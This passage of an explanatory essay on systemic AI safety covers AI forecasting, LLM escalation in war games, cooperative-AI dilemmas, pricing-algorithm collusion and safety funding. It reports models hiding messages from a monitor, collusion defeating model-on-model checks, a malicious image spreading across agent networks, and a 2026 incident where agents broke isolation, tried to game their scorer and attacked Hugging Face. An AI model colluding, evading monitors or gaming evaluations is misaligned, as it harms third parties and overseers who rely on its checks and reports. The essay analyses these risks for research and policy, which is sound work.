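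The intelligence study gives some reason to protect that scepticism. On average, reading the reports did not make the five analysts more accurate. But when an analyst moved in the opposite direction from what a report implied, the move was usually correct. An institution could preserve this independent judgement by having officials write down their own probability before they see the AI's. Large differences would then show where discussion is most useful. The Swift Centre's director considers this the main benefit of using numbers.

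### Language models in simulated crises

The 2021 agenda suggested that AI advice might help most in crises, when bad advice could also do the most damage. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had language models play eight fictional countries, choosing actions each turn that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

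Those models are now obsolete, but the concern remains with newer ones. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose to give way or withdraw. The rules differed from those of the earlier experiment, so we can't compare the two to tell whether models have become more or less aggressive.

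In both experiments the models made the decisions. An adviser has less power, and a human leader might reject a reckless suggestion, or might accept it, given how persuasive AI can be. Researchers could run the same simulated crisis with teams of experienced officials, some with an AI adviser and some without, and compare how far they escalate. This would test the 2021 proposal more directly than games between models.

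### Testing the whole chain

On present evidence, the weakest step is from believing a forecast to acting on it. Researchers have measured forecast accuracy thousands of times and have run a few trials of people forecasting with AI. But apart from a few cases, such as the Czech ministries, they have hardly any evidence that forecasts change institutions' decisions, and none of those cases shows what would have happened without the forecasts.

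A trial could supply that evidence by using routine decisions, such as how much emergency housing to reserve each month or when to order more medicine. Officials would first name the decision and the probability that would change it. Researchers would then provide a normal briefing for every decision and, for a randomly chosen half, add an AI forecast and a short list of missed considerations. For each decision, they would record when the official read the briefing, the official's probability estimate before and after reading it, what the official did, and what the result cost. If the AI made no difference, these records would show which step had failed.

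The trial would have to be large. If 60 per cent of decisions normally turn out well and the AI raises this to 70 per cent, researchers would need about 360 decisions in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. If the AI raises it only to 63 per cent, they would need about 4,200. A big health service or aid agency makes that many comparable decisions. Nuclear crises are too rare for such a trial, so evidence about them will have to come mostly from simulations.

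## Does research on cooperative AI reduce conflict or enable collusion?

Forecasts and advice help one institution decide well, but the sides in a conflict can each decide sensibly for themselves and still all end up worse off. Research on cooperative AI, the third strand of systemic safety, aims to help AI systems and people prevent such outcomes. However, many of the skills that help two parties avoid conflict also help them cheat a third.

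### What cooperation requires

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, set out the field's agenda. They describe four capabilities that cooperation requires, and illustrate them with self-driving cars:

- Understanding means knowing what others want, believe and can do. A car has to judge whether a pedestrian who is walking fast and looking at a phone has noticed it.
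- Communication means getting information across reliably. A car waiting in a narrow car park needs to tell the drivers behind it that another car is about to pull out.
- Commitment means making promises that others can rely on. One driver may let another cross the lane only if the other will keep moving and not stay there.
- Institutions are the norms, rules and organisations that shape everyone's incentives. A congestion charge is one example, and AI might help a city set it well.

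The same capabilities matter between countries. Most countries would gain from pooling medical supplies before a pandemic, but a government may break its promise to share them once its own hospitals fill up. Better translation or forecasting won't solve that problem, because the other governments already understand the promise and doubt that it will be kept.

### Why aligned systems can still end in conflict

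Woodside and Hendrycks rated cooperative AI the most important of the three strands. One of their reasons for working on it was that AI systems aligned with different people can still end up in conflict. Hammond and colleagues give the everyday example of an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later.

Such an assistant does exactly what its user wants. But if everyone has one, restaurants will look fully booked while half their tables are empty. Aligning each assistant better with its user would not solve this problem, and might worsen it by making the assistants book faster.

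War can have a similar structure. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Clifton (2020) considers two countries that dispute a territory. Suppose the territory is worth 100 units to either country, the first has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and each side loses 20 units by fighting. On average, war leaves them with 40 and 20 units. If they instead let a simulator they both trust pick the winner at the same odds, they could expect 60 and 40.

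The loser of the draw may still refuse to hand over the territory. Each country also has a reason to exaggerate its strength, so they may never agree on the odds. Clifton takes both explanations for conflict from the political scientist James Fearon, who asked why rational states go to war. Cooperative AI might reduce both problems by making promises easier to verify and private information safer to reveal.

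### A dilemma in four numbers

Suppose two AI companies each decide whether to finish their safety tests (cooperate) or release a product early (defect). The table gives invented payoffs, with company A's first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. A does better by defecting whatever B does, and B is in the same position. So both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated. Game theorists call this the Prisoner's Dilemma.

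In Clifton's formal definition of a social dilemma, mutual cooperation must yield more than mutual defection (3 > 1), cooperating alone (3 > 0) and an even mix of exploiting and being exploited (2 × 3 > 5 + 0). There must also be a motive to defect, which can be greed or fear. Greed is the gain from defecting against a cooperator, here 5 − 3 = 2. Fear is the loss a player avoids by defecting when the other side defects, here 1 − 0 = 1.

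The motive for defecting affects the remedy. If releasing early against a careful rival had a payoff of only 2, greed would no longer be a reason to defect, and each company would test as long as it trusted the other to do so. Talking might then be enough. With a payoff of 5, even a company that fully trusts its rival gains by defecting.

Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose the companies face the same choice every year, and each threatens to defect for ever if the other defects once. The discount factor, δ, measures how much a payoff next year counts compared with the same payoff now. Permanent cooperation is worth:

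3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ)

A company that defects gets 5 this year and 1 in every later year:

5 + δ / (1 − δ)

Cooperation is at least as good if:

δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

At a discount factor of 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 and defection 14. At 0.3, cooperation is worth about 4.3 and defection about 5.4, so the threat doesn't deter defection. If the companies discount the future only because they might not meet again, the chance of another round must be at least 50% for the threat to work.

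AI agents may often fall below this threshold. An agent that can reappear under a new name has little reason to fear that a former partner will remember it, so a reputation system for agents also needs a way to verify identities. The threat also makes no allowance for mistakes. If there is a 1 per cent chance each round that one side mistakes cooperation for defection, cooperation has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 rounds. Tit-for-tat, which copies the other side's last move, at least lets a player who has defected win back cooperation.

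### Promises that the other side can check

Dafoe and colleagues describe a solution that works even if the parties meet only once. Suppose company A can bind itself to cooperate if and only if B cooperates, and B can verify that commitment. B then gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates. An unconditional promise from A would not work, because B could defect and get 5.

B does not need to be certain that A's commitment is real. Let q be the probability that it is, and suppose that A will defect if it isn't. B expects 3q from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so cooperation is worthwhile if q is above one-third. B needs more reliable verification if it would lose more from a betrayal. For example, if B lost 10 units by cooperating alone, instead of getting nothing, q would have to exceed about 85 per cent.

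AI agents might be unusually good at making commitments to cooperate because other machines can read their code. Hammond and colleagues caution that many results in this area are still theoretical. The billions of numbers inside a language model are harder to inspect than a short program that cooperates if the other side does.

Commitments can also make a conflict worse. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, but if both do it at once, they crash. Clifton fears similar "commitment races" between AI systems that hurry to make threats before their rivals can. Transparency lets one side detect a dangerous commitment early, but it also makes the commitment more useful, since throwing away the wheel achieves nothing if the other driver can't see it.

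Dafoe and colleagues suggest favouring commitments that take effect only with every party's consent, such as contracts. This would exclude most blackmail, because the victim would have no reason to sign, but it would not protect people outside the contract.

### Fishing from the same lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested language-model agents in a larger social dilemma, using a simulation called GovSim. In one version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, then see one another's catches and talk. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's capacity. If fewer than five tons remain, fishing ends for good.

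Each agent can catch 10 tons a month indefinitely, because the 50 tons that remain double to 100. If each takes only 12 tons, they empty the lake in the third month. The first catch leaves 40 tons, which grow back to 80, and the second leaves 20, which grow back to 40, less than the 60 tons the agents catch each month.

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on the lake, a shared pasture and a polluted river, with five runs of each. They counted a run as a success if the resource lasted 12 months. These are some of the results:

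| Model | Successful runs | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.0% | 6.6 |
| Qwen-110B | 20.0% | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 3.9 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0% | 1.0 |

GPT-4o succeeded in 8 of 15 runs and Claude 3 Opus in 7, so the experiment doesn't establish which was better. The gap between them and the weakest models is much clearer. Llama-3-70B agents averaged a total of 20 tons or units each before the resource collapsed, while GPT-4o agents averaged 66. Perfect management would have given each agent 120.

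Allowing the agents to talk reduced overuse by 21 per cent, and negotiation made up 62 per cent of what they wrote. Models that were better at forming beliefs about the other agents also tended to sustain the resource for longer, with a correlation of 0.83. These findings support Dafoe and colleagues' emphasis on understanding and communication, though a correlation across models can't separate skill at forming beliefs about others from general capability.

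Another change, prompting each agent to consider what would happen if everyone acted as it did, improved survival significantly. A simpler explanation than moral reasoning may be that the prompt, as worded in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), also states how much everyone can take before the stock shrinks, which many models were miscalculating. A fairer test of moral reasoning would give one group of agents only this number and another group both the number and the instruction to consider everyone acting alike.

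Piatti and colleagues also tested what happened when a newcomer that sought only its own profit joined four established GPT-4o agents. The share of successful runs fell from 53.3 to 33.3 per cent, and average gains almost halved, from 66.0 to 34.8. Social pressure did not reliably restrain the newcomer, although in one run it took a large catch and then reduced it after the others objected.

### Do more capable models cooperate more?

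In GovSim, greater capability generally helped, because even a selfish agent gains by preserving the lake if it plans far enough ahead. Better planning prevents mistakes, but an agent still has a motive to defect when defecting really is in its interest, and better planning could help it recognise such cases. For example, if two players know which round is the last, both defect in that round because cooperating can bring them no later benefit. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they defect from the start. Two players who never reason this way may do better than two who do.

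The choice of model also matters. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had populations of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini agents play a repeated dilemma over several generations, with later agents inheriting successful strategies. The three kinds of population differed in how much they cooperated, and the Claude populations maintained consistently high cooperation. Greater capability has not reliably made models more conciliatory, since much newer models still never chose to give way in Payne's 2026 nuclear simulations.

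Most of these tests also use copies of one model, which may make cooperation easier. GovSim's five agents, for example, all run on the same language model. An agent that meets its own copy might reason that the copy will probably make the same choice, so its own cooperation is evidence that the copy will cooperate too. If it expects a matching choice with probability r, the payoffs in the earlier table give cooperation an expected value of 3r and defection r + 5(1 − r). Cooperation looks better when r is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Decision theorists disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, since an agent's choice does not cause its copy's choice. If models do reason this way, they will cooperate less well with a rival company's agents than tests with copies suggest.

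Melting Pot, a suite of simulated games, and the Concordia contest, which used language-model agents, were designed to test agents with unfamiliar partners. Hammond and colleagues want more work of this kind, because most research on how agents play with new partners has used simple games in which all players have the same goal.

Researchers have also begun to add institutions to these games. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) studies self-government in a GovSim commons and cites other recent studies of elected leaders, reputation and sanctions. Institutions are worth testing because they don't require every developer to build a cooperative agent. In the companies' dilemma, a sanction that subtracted 3 units from a defector's payoff would reduce the payoff for exploiting a cooperator from 5 to 2, so even a selfish company would prefer to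 match its rival's cooperation.

### Petrol stations play the same game

Now suppose the two players in the table are petrol stations. Cooperating means keeping the price high, and defecting means undercutting the other station. Both stations earn more if both keep prices high, and by the same calculation as before, the threat of a permanent price war sustains high prices whenever the discount factor is at least 0.5. The table lists only the stations' payoffs and omits the drivers' losses from higher prices.

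Software can make this kind of collusion easier. If a station can match a rival's price cut within minutes, the rival gains very little by undercutting it. The stations don't need to communicate, and their owners may never have intended to collude, because a program designed to maximize profit can learn the strategy on its own.

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where many petrol stations began using adaptive pricing software in 2017. According to Hammond and colleagues, a 2020 study by Assad and colleagues found that adoption raised margins over wholesale prices by 28 per cent in markets with two competing stations and by 9 per cent across all non-monopoly markets. These percentages apply to the margin, not the whole price. If the margin was 8 cents a litre, a 28 per cent rise would add about €1.10 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank.

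Stations chose whether to adopt the software, so those that did may have differed in other ways that affected their margins. But the larger increase where only two stations compete is consistent with collusion, which is easier to sustain between two firms than among many. In other studies, simple learning programs have colluded in simulated markets, and there is evidence of similar behavior on a large online marketplace in Belgium and the Netherlands.

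High prices alone don't prove collusion. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other in a feedback loop until both had priced a biology textbook at $24 million. A profitable agreement would have stopped at a price somebody might pay. Collusion depends on punishing competitors that undercut the others, so an investigator would want to know whether the programs do this.

Regulators might be able to hinder collusion by changing market rules. In one study that Hammond and colleagues cite, forcing sellers to change prices in larger steps obstructed collusion. Researchers have mostly studied such remedies in narrow economic models, and the remedies may not work on agents that negotiate in ordinary language.

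### Would a kinder disposition prevent collusion?

To avoid teaching agents to collude, Woodside and Hendrycks (2022) recommended giving them general dispositions, such as helping strangers, returning favours and caring whether others achieve their goals. They argued that collusion happens within a particular group, while cooperativeness is useful in a large group that others can join. Collusion also often depends on secrecy and lies, so training agents to be honest should make collusion harder.

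The petrol market is a difficult case for this proposal. Stations can collude without secrecy because they display their prices on signs, which lets each one respond quickly to a rival's price cut. Their collusion also depends on returning favours, since each station keeps its price high as long as its rival does.

A disposition to help strangers is more promising if drivers count as strangers. Suppose collusion raises the stations' combined payoff from 2 to 6 but leaves drivers 5 worse off. A pricing agent that gave everyone equal weight would calculate a net loss of 1 and cut its price. But the station's owner would probably replace it with software that earns more. Competition between developers could therefore remove the disposition that researchers had added, unless the law also penalised the alternatives.

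Honesty has clearer benefits where agents have to hide their plans. Hammond and colleagues report an experiment in which one language model tried to pass a hidden message to another while an equally capable model watched. GPT-4 succeeded without detection 26 per cent of the time, GPT-3.5 18 per cent, and GPT-2 never. An agent trained not to deceive its overseer might refuse such a task. Without that training, more capable models may become better at secret coordination simply because they are better with language.

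Collusion between models matters for AI safety because several safety methods use one model to check another. A company might have a second model read the first one's work and report anything suspicious. If the two collude, the check fails, and the company may trust the first model more than it would have without the check.

Researchers could test a new training method on pairs of tasks that require the same skill. In one task cooperation would help everybody, and in the other it would harm a third party or break an instruction. These invented results show what they might find:

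| | Agents cooperate when it helps everyone | Agents collude against a third party |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 30% |
| After training in coordination | 80% | 60% |
| After training in general dispositions | 75% | 20% |

Training in coordination looks better if only the first measure is considered, but it also doubles collusion on the second measure. A cooperation benchmark such as GovSim would miss this increase.

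### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

In July 2026, AI agents colluded on a scale that surprised its investigators. OpenAI had meant to isolate the tens of thousands of agents it launched in a cybersecurity evaluation from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board, sharing more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

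Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, so they shared an interest in cheating the program that scored them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. The agents divided up the work and developed norms for claiming, pausing and vetoing it. One agent became a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work traceable to it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gain information for what they called the "collective".

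Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, reports in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that completely separate agents had formed large teams. She had assumed that a few agents had broken out separately, or that one agent had created several others.

Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material to read that they relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the published findings, though METR says that any redactions important to its conclusions are noted. METR took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models. The number of messages is probably more reliable than the account of the motives of the agents under investigation, which is based on their written reasoning.

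The incident is the hardest test so far of the 2022 proposal. These agents were strangers, in the sense that they had separate tasks and had never interacted. The group was open to other agents that found it, and members helped one another even when doing so somewhat disadvantaged them. Woodside and Hendrycks had expected a disposition to help strangers to be of little use for collusion, but something that looked very like that disposition was useful here. The agents had too little concern for Hugging Face and for the people who had told them to work alone.

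A defender of the proposal could reply that, as far as is known, nobody had trained these agents the way it recommends, and that their shared interest in a passing score may explain why they helped. At least one agent reportedly declined to join because it judged the activity malicious. This suggests that a wider concern for others can stop an individual agent, though one refusal did not stop the other 700. A disposition to help therefore has to extend to the people who would be harmed, including those who can't take part in the conversation.

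There is no sign that research on cooperative AI caused the incident. The agents used general skills in language and planning, which AI companies develop for commercial reasons. Because AI systems can already collude, the objection that such research will give them this ability is weaker, and so is the case for research that only makes agents better at working together. Research on detecting collusion, or on getting agents to refuse to join in, looks more useful because commercial progress doesn't seem to provide these automatically.

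Dafoe and colleagues still expected large, widely shared improvements in cooperative skill to do more good than harm. They argued that cooperation benefits its participants, that gains in the ability to coerce tend to cancel out, and that larger cooperative groups have historically outperformed smaller, predatory ones. Sharing matters because drivers with AI assistants that compared prices and bought fuel together could resist two colluding stations, while drivers without such help would pay more. Like the drivers without assistants, Hugging Face was outside the cooperating group and could not bargain with it.

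### Faster connections, faster failures

Woodside and Hendrycks also recorded the criticism that, even if no agent colludes, cooperation creates more connections through which failures can spread. Systems that work closely together may be more efficient under normal conditions but suffer larger disasters when something goes wrong.

Small errors can accumulate over repeated steps. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and tested after each rewrite whether the model could answer ten factual questions about the original. Correct answers fell from about 96 per cent to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite. On average, each rewrite lost about 6 per cent of the remaining correct answers, which might seem acceptable to someone who checked only one step.

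Harmful instructions can spread much faster. In a simulation that Hammond and colleagues cite, a single malicious image could compromise a network of up to a million agents, and the number of steps needed grew only logarithmically with the network's size. If the number of compromised agents doubled at each step, it would reach a million in 20 steps. As with layered defences, the danger is greater when all the agents run on the same underlying model.

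Operators can reduce this risk by using different models, introducing updates gradually and dividing agents into groups with checks between them. The Hugging Face incident shows that these divisions have to withstand agents that try to cross them. If a million agents are divided into 1,000 equal groups, a harmful instruction that enters one group may reach only 1,000 agents, but a useful discovery will also stay within its group. Warnings would need a separate channel that reaches every group faster than ordinary messages do.

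## Would this work be done without safety funding, and who counts it as safety?

AI companies already train agents to work together because customers will pay for it, so a charity that funds the same skill may add little. The same doubt applies to cyberdefense and forecasting. A safety funder needs to estimate how much of a project would go ahead without its money:

Extra work = grant × (1 − share that would have happened anyway)

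A $1 million grant buys $100,000 of extra work if 90 per cent of the work would have happened anyway, and $800,000 if only 20 per cent would have. The first grant is the better choice only if each dollar of extra work does more than eight times as much good. This calculation leaves out timing, and bringing a security tool forward by six months could be worth a lot even if a company would have built it eventually.

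### Cyberdefense has the most money

The market research company Gartner (2026) forecast that spending on AI for cybersecurity would rise from $25.9 billion in 2025 to $51.3 billion in 2026 and $86.0 billion in 2027. These figures are for sales and probably include ordinary security products that rely only partly on AI, so they are weak evidence about research. But businesses clearly buy intrusion detectors without encouragement from safety charities. Gartner (2025) put total security spending at $213 billion for 2025, and Software Strategies Blog reports a newer forecast of $247.5 billion for 2026.

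The 2021 agenda focused more on protecting AI systems, and the market for that is much smaller. Gartner (2026) expects it to grow by 68.7 per cent to almost $4.8 billion in 2027, which implies about $2.8 billion in 2026. Much of the demand comes from businesses that want to secure the AI they use. Protecting a leading developer's weights from an intelligence agency is a different job, and the developer may spend too little on it. If a theft would cost the developer $1 billion and everyone else $10 billion, only the developer's own loss gives it a commercial reason to prevent the theft.

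AI companies and governments also fund defensive work, such as Google's agents and DARPA's competition. It's hard to say whether Anthropic's $35 million in credits for open-source security is safety funding or marketing, since the credits both protect users and introduce programmers to the company's models.

None of this helps unpaid maintainers much. If they need four hours to deal with each of the 5,087 reports that Anthropic had sent by November 2026, the work would take about 20,300 hours, or 12 years of full-time work. At $150,000 a year, that would cost $1.8 million, which is tiny compared with the commercial market. Companies that rely on the software could easily afford it, but each can wait for another to pay. Money alone wouldn't solve the problem, because some people qualified to judge a patch don't want a second job.

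### Forecasts that nobody can profit from

Commercial interest in forecasting is harder to measure, because trading firms have good reason to keep their methods and budgets private. But start-ups such as Cassi AI, Mantic and FutureSearch build forecasting systems, and xAI and Google DeepMind have entered ForecastBench. The critic who called forecasting overrated put total charitable spending on it at tens of millions of dollars a year, though much of that went to human forecasting.

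Trading can benefit the public too. If a contract that pays $1 when an event happens costs 60 cents, a trader who thinks the chance is 70 per cent will buy it. Enough such purchases push the price towards 70 cents, and anyone can see the price for free. But traders need someone to bet against, and while many people have opinions on American interest rates, very few have opinions on how many school places one Czech region will need next spring.

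Prediction markets are also badly suited to forecasting the worst events. A contract that pays out after a nuclear war is worth little to a holder who may not be alive to collect, so its price could stay low even if traders thought war was likely. These are the events that the 2021 agenda treated as most important for leaders to foresee.

Governments could pay for the missing forecasts, but what happened to the prediction markets inside the American and British governments is discouraging. Public bodies also still need help choosing questions, and a trial to test whether the answers improve decisions. If a company paid for such a trial, its competitors could use the results for free.

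### Agents that belong to different companies

A company that runs 1,000 agents will pay to stop them interfering with one another. It has less reason to pay for rules for how its agents deal with a rival's, since the rival would share the benefit. It may have reason to oppose rules against collusion, as the petrol stations would.

Industry has built some of the infrastructure agents need to interact, including common protocols for messages and payments. Businesses want these protocols because they make trade possible. But most tools for monitoring agents work only inside one company's systems, so they can miss problems that arise between companies.

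The main specialist funder is the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity backed by a $15 million commitment from the philanthropic funder Macroscopic Ventures. Its annual grants have been small. According to the foundation's *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*, new grants came to £657,000 in 2024, and 150 people applied for 16 PhD fellowships. One of its largest early grants gave a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University $500,000 over about four years.

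Much more money became available in June 2026, when the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* offered grants of up to $300,000 or $1 million for research on large numbers of agents that different organisations deploy. (ARIA is a British government research agency.) At those maximums, $10 million would fund 10 to 33 projects. The foundation expects market forces to solve some of the problems and others to "fall through the gaps". It wants researchers to build realistic test environments, study how networks of agents fail, attack the systems that handle identity and reputation, and find ways to monitor whole populations of agents.

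Google DeepMind, which develops the agents, is a partner in this call. AI companies also help pay for several other safety funds, so it is misleading to strictly separate commercial money from safety money. A better question is whether the company would have paid for the work without an interest in safety.

### Two British programmes

The UK AI Security Institute has raised more for work on models, through its Alignment Project, than for systemic safety. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports 60 projects and £27 million in funding. The Alignment Project began in July 2025 with over £15 million and later gained £12 million more, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

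It isn't clear that the 60 projects received all £27 million. The institute's announcement and the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* both describe that sum as the total available. But the project's website, also run by the UK AI Security Institute, says the first round awarded over £27 million. The announcement promised another round, which would also need funding.

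| | Systemic safety grants | Alignment Project, first round |
|---|---|---|
| Money | £4 million in the first phase | Up to about £27 million |
| Applications | Over 300 | Over 800 |
| Projects funded | 20 | 60 |
| Success rate | About 1 in 15 | About 1 in 13 |
| Size of grant | Up to £200,000 | Typically £50,000 to £1 million |

The range in the last cell comes from the UK government's *The Alignment Project*. If all £27 million went to the 60 projects, the average grant was £450,000, more than twice the maximum systemic safety grant.

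Applicants for the systemic grants succeeded at nearly the same rate as applicants to the Alignment Project, despite the smaller budget. But success rates are a weak measure of need, because researchers write more applications when a fund is large or well known. The Alignment Project attracted new partners and planned a second round, while the second phase of the systemic grants remains unconfirmed, which is stronger evidence of a difference between the two.

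### Are the three strands still neglected?

In 2022, Woodside and Hendrycks gave all three strands the maximum score of three dots for neglectedness. On the same list, they gave one dot to transparency, the effort to understand what happens inside a model, because it had many funders and a large community. They mentioned several tens of millions of dollars from DARPA.

By that standard, cyberdefense now deserves one dot. The original reason, that security researchers lacked computing power, is also weaker now that AI companies give away credits and run scans for free. Forecasting probably deserves two dots. The field now has hundreds of bots, several start-ups and entries from major AI companies, so "few care" no longer describes it, though it was fair in 2022.

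The case for keeping three dots is strongest for cooperative AI, because the foundation's new grants for 2024 total no more than one large Alignment Project award. If the 2026 call leads to regular funding on that scale, two dots would be fairer.

These averages don't show the differences within each strand. A funder could reasonably refuse to support another intrusion detector and still pay people to review patches for an important open-source program.

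### The same work under different headings

Published agendas place the three strands in different categories, and their lists often serve different purposes. More than 100 scientists, officials and company staff from 13 countries met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for technical AI safety research. They made societal resilience a fourth main area, beside risk assessment, development and control, because misuse and accidents had shown that prevention was insufficient. The resilience area includes tools that favour defenders and speed up patching, as well as reputation systems, mediation and contracts for AI agents.

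The Singapore group barely covers institutional decision-making. It wanted better forecasts of AI's progress and effects, but its seven policy areas, which range from cyber misuse to child safety, don't include helping leaders to judge a war or a pandemic. Its stated test was whether research makes AI more trustworthy and not merely more powerful. The group's list is broader than this test, because a tool that patches a water company's software makes AI neither more trustworthy nor more powerful.

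*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) reviews the problems that AI2050, a $125 million programme funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, thinks must be solved for AI to benefit society by 2050. None of the ten headings names cyberdefense, forecasting or cooperation between agents, though parts of them could fit under geopolitical disruption, governance or responsible deployment. The first problem on the list is making AI more capable, so being on the list wouldn't make a strand safety research in the sense that Hendrycks and his co-authors use.

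Of the three areas, cooperation has the least settled classification. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* covers it in a part on AI and society, separate from the chapter on safety. The Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* calls very similar work, including research on preventing collusion, "multi-agent security".

The AI Safety Fund, a collaboration of leading AI developers and philanthropists with over $10 million, has paid the University of Toronto to study how sanctions regulate groups of language-model agents, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. It also paid the University of Illinois to evaluate the cybersecurity risks of agents that use computers, though that project measures the risks rather than building defences against them.

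The Alignment Project gave a grant to the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris and their colleagues, who plan partly to design institutions and "rules of the game" around deployed AI systems. Someone who knew only that description might expect to find the grant among the systemic grants rather than the alignment ones.

### Four tests, applied to three strands

Most of these disagreements come from using different tests of what counts as safety research. Four are common, at least implicitly:

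| Test | Cyberdefense | Forecasting and advice | Cooperative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose: do people do it to make AI safer? | Seldom; most buyers want to protect their own business | Sometimes; traders want profit | Usually, in work that charities fund |
| Effect: does it make catastrophe less likely? | Plausibly, if it protects powerful models or vital infrastructure | Unproven; few forecasts have changed decisions | Unproven; it could reduce conflict or help collusion |
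| Neglectedness: would it otherwise go undone? | Mostly no, apart from open-source repairs | Partly; public bodies get less than traders | Often, where agents belong to rival companies |
| No capabilities externality: does it avoid making AI more capable in general? | Yes for a simple detector; doubtful for training a model to find flaws | Yes for combining forecasts; unknown for training | Yes for a reputation system; doubtful for training in strategy |

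No strand passes or fails every test, because each contains very different projects. Mozilla's 271 repairs to Firefox had a commercial purpose and would fail the neglectedness test, but they would pass the capabilities test because Mozilla used an existing model. A reputation system for agents does well on the tests of purpose, neglectedness and capabilities, but nobody has shown that it would prevent a catastrophe.

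Purpose is the weakest test of whether work counts as safety research. It is easy to claim, and a programmer's worry about AI doesn't make a patch to a water company's software any more effective. Neglectedness is useful for deciding where to put the next grant, but it is a strange way to define safety research. By that definition, transparency would have stopped counting once it became popular, yet Woodside and Hendrycks kept it on their list with a single dot for neglectedness.

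To make their list, a problem had to be one that ML researchers could study empirically and without capabilities externalities. The second condition is a sensible limit on harm, but it would also rule out some work on models. For example, the Singapore group warned that methods for overseeing very capable AI could help developers build systems that people can't reliably monitor. A critic who uses this condition to exclude forecasting has to apply it just as strictly to alignment.

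A project's effect on catastrophic risk is the criterion closest to what most funders in this field care about, but it is also the hardest to measure. If funders used it, applicants would at least have to supply the threat model that the 2021 agenda left out.

### What depends on the label

Whether work counts as safety matters most when funding or permission depends on it. A fund for alignment research may reject a trial of AI forecasts in a health service, and a health funder may reject it as AI research, so the trial could go unfunded even if it would be useful to both.

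The definition of safety also affects how companies report their work. Suppose an AI company has 1,000 researchers, of whom 50 work on alignment and 150 build a security product for sale. It can say that 5 per cent of them work on safety if only alignment counts, or 20 per cent if security counts too. If a regulator required 15 per cent, the company would have to move 100 more people to alignment under the narrow definition, but would already comply under the broad one. Reporting separate figures for alignment, security and other systemic work would remove this ambiguity.

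The definition of safety research would matter more in a pause on advanced AI development that exempted such research. If the exemption depended on purpose, a company could keep training a more powerful model by saying that defenders needed it to find software flaws. Under a test of capabilities externalities, the company would have to stop the training but could still use its existing models to repair software.
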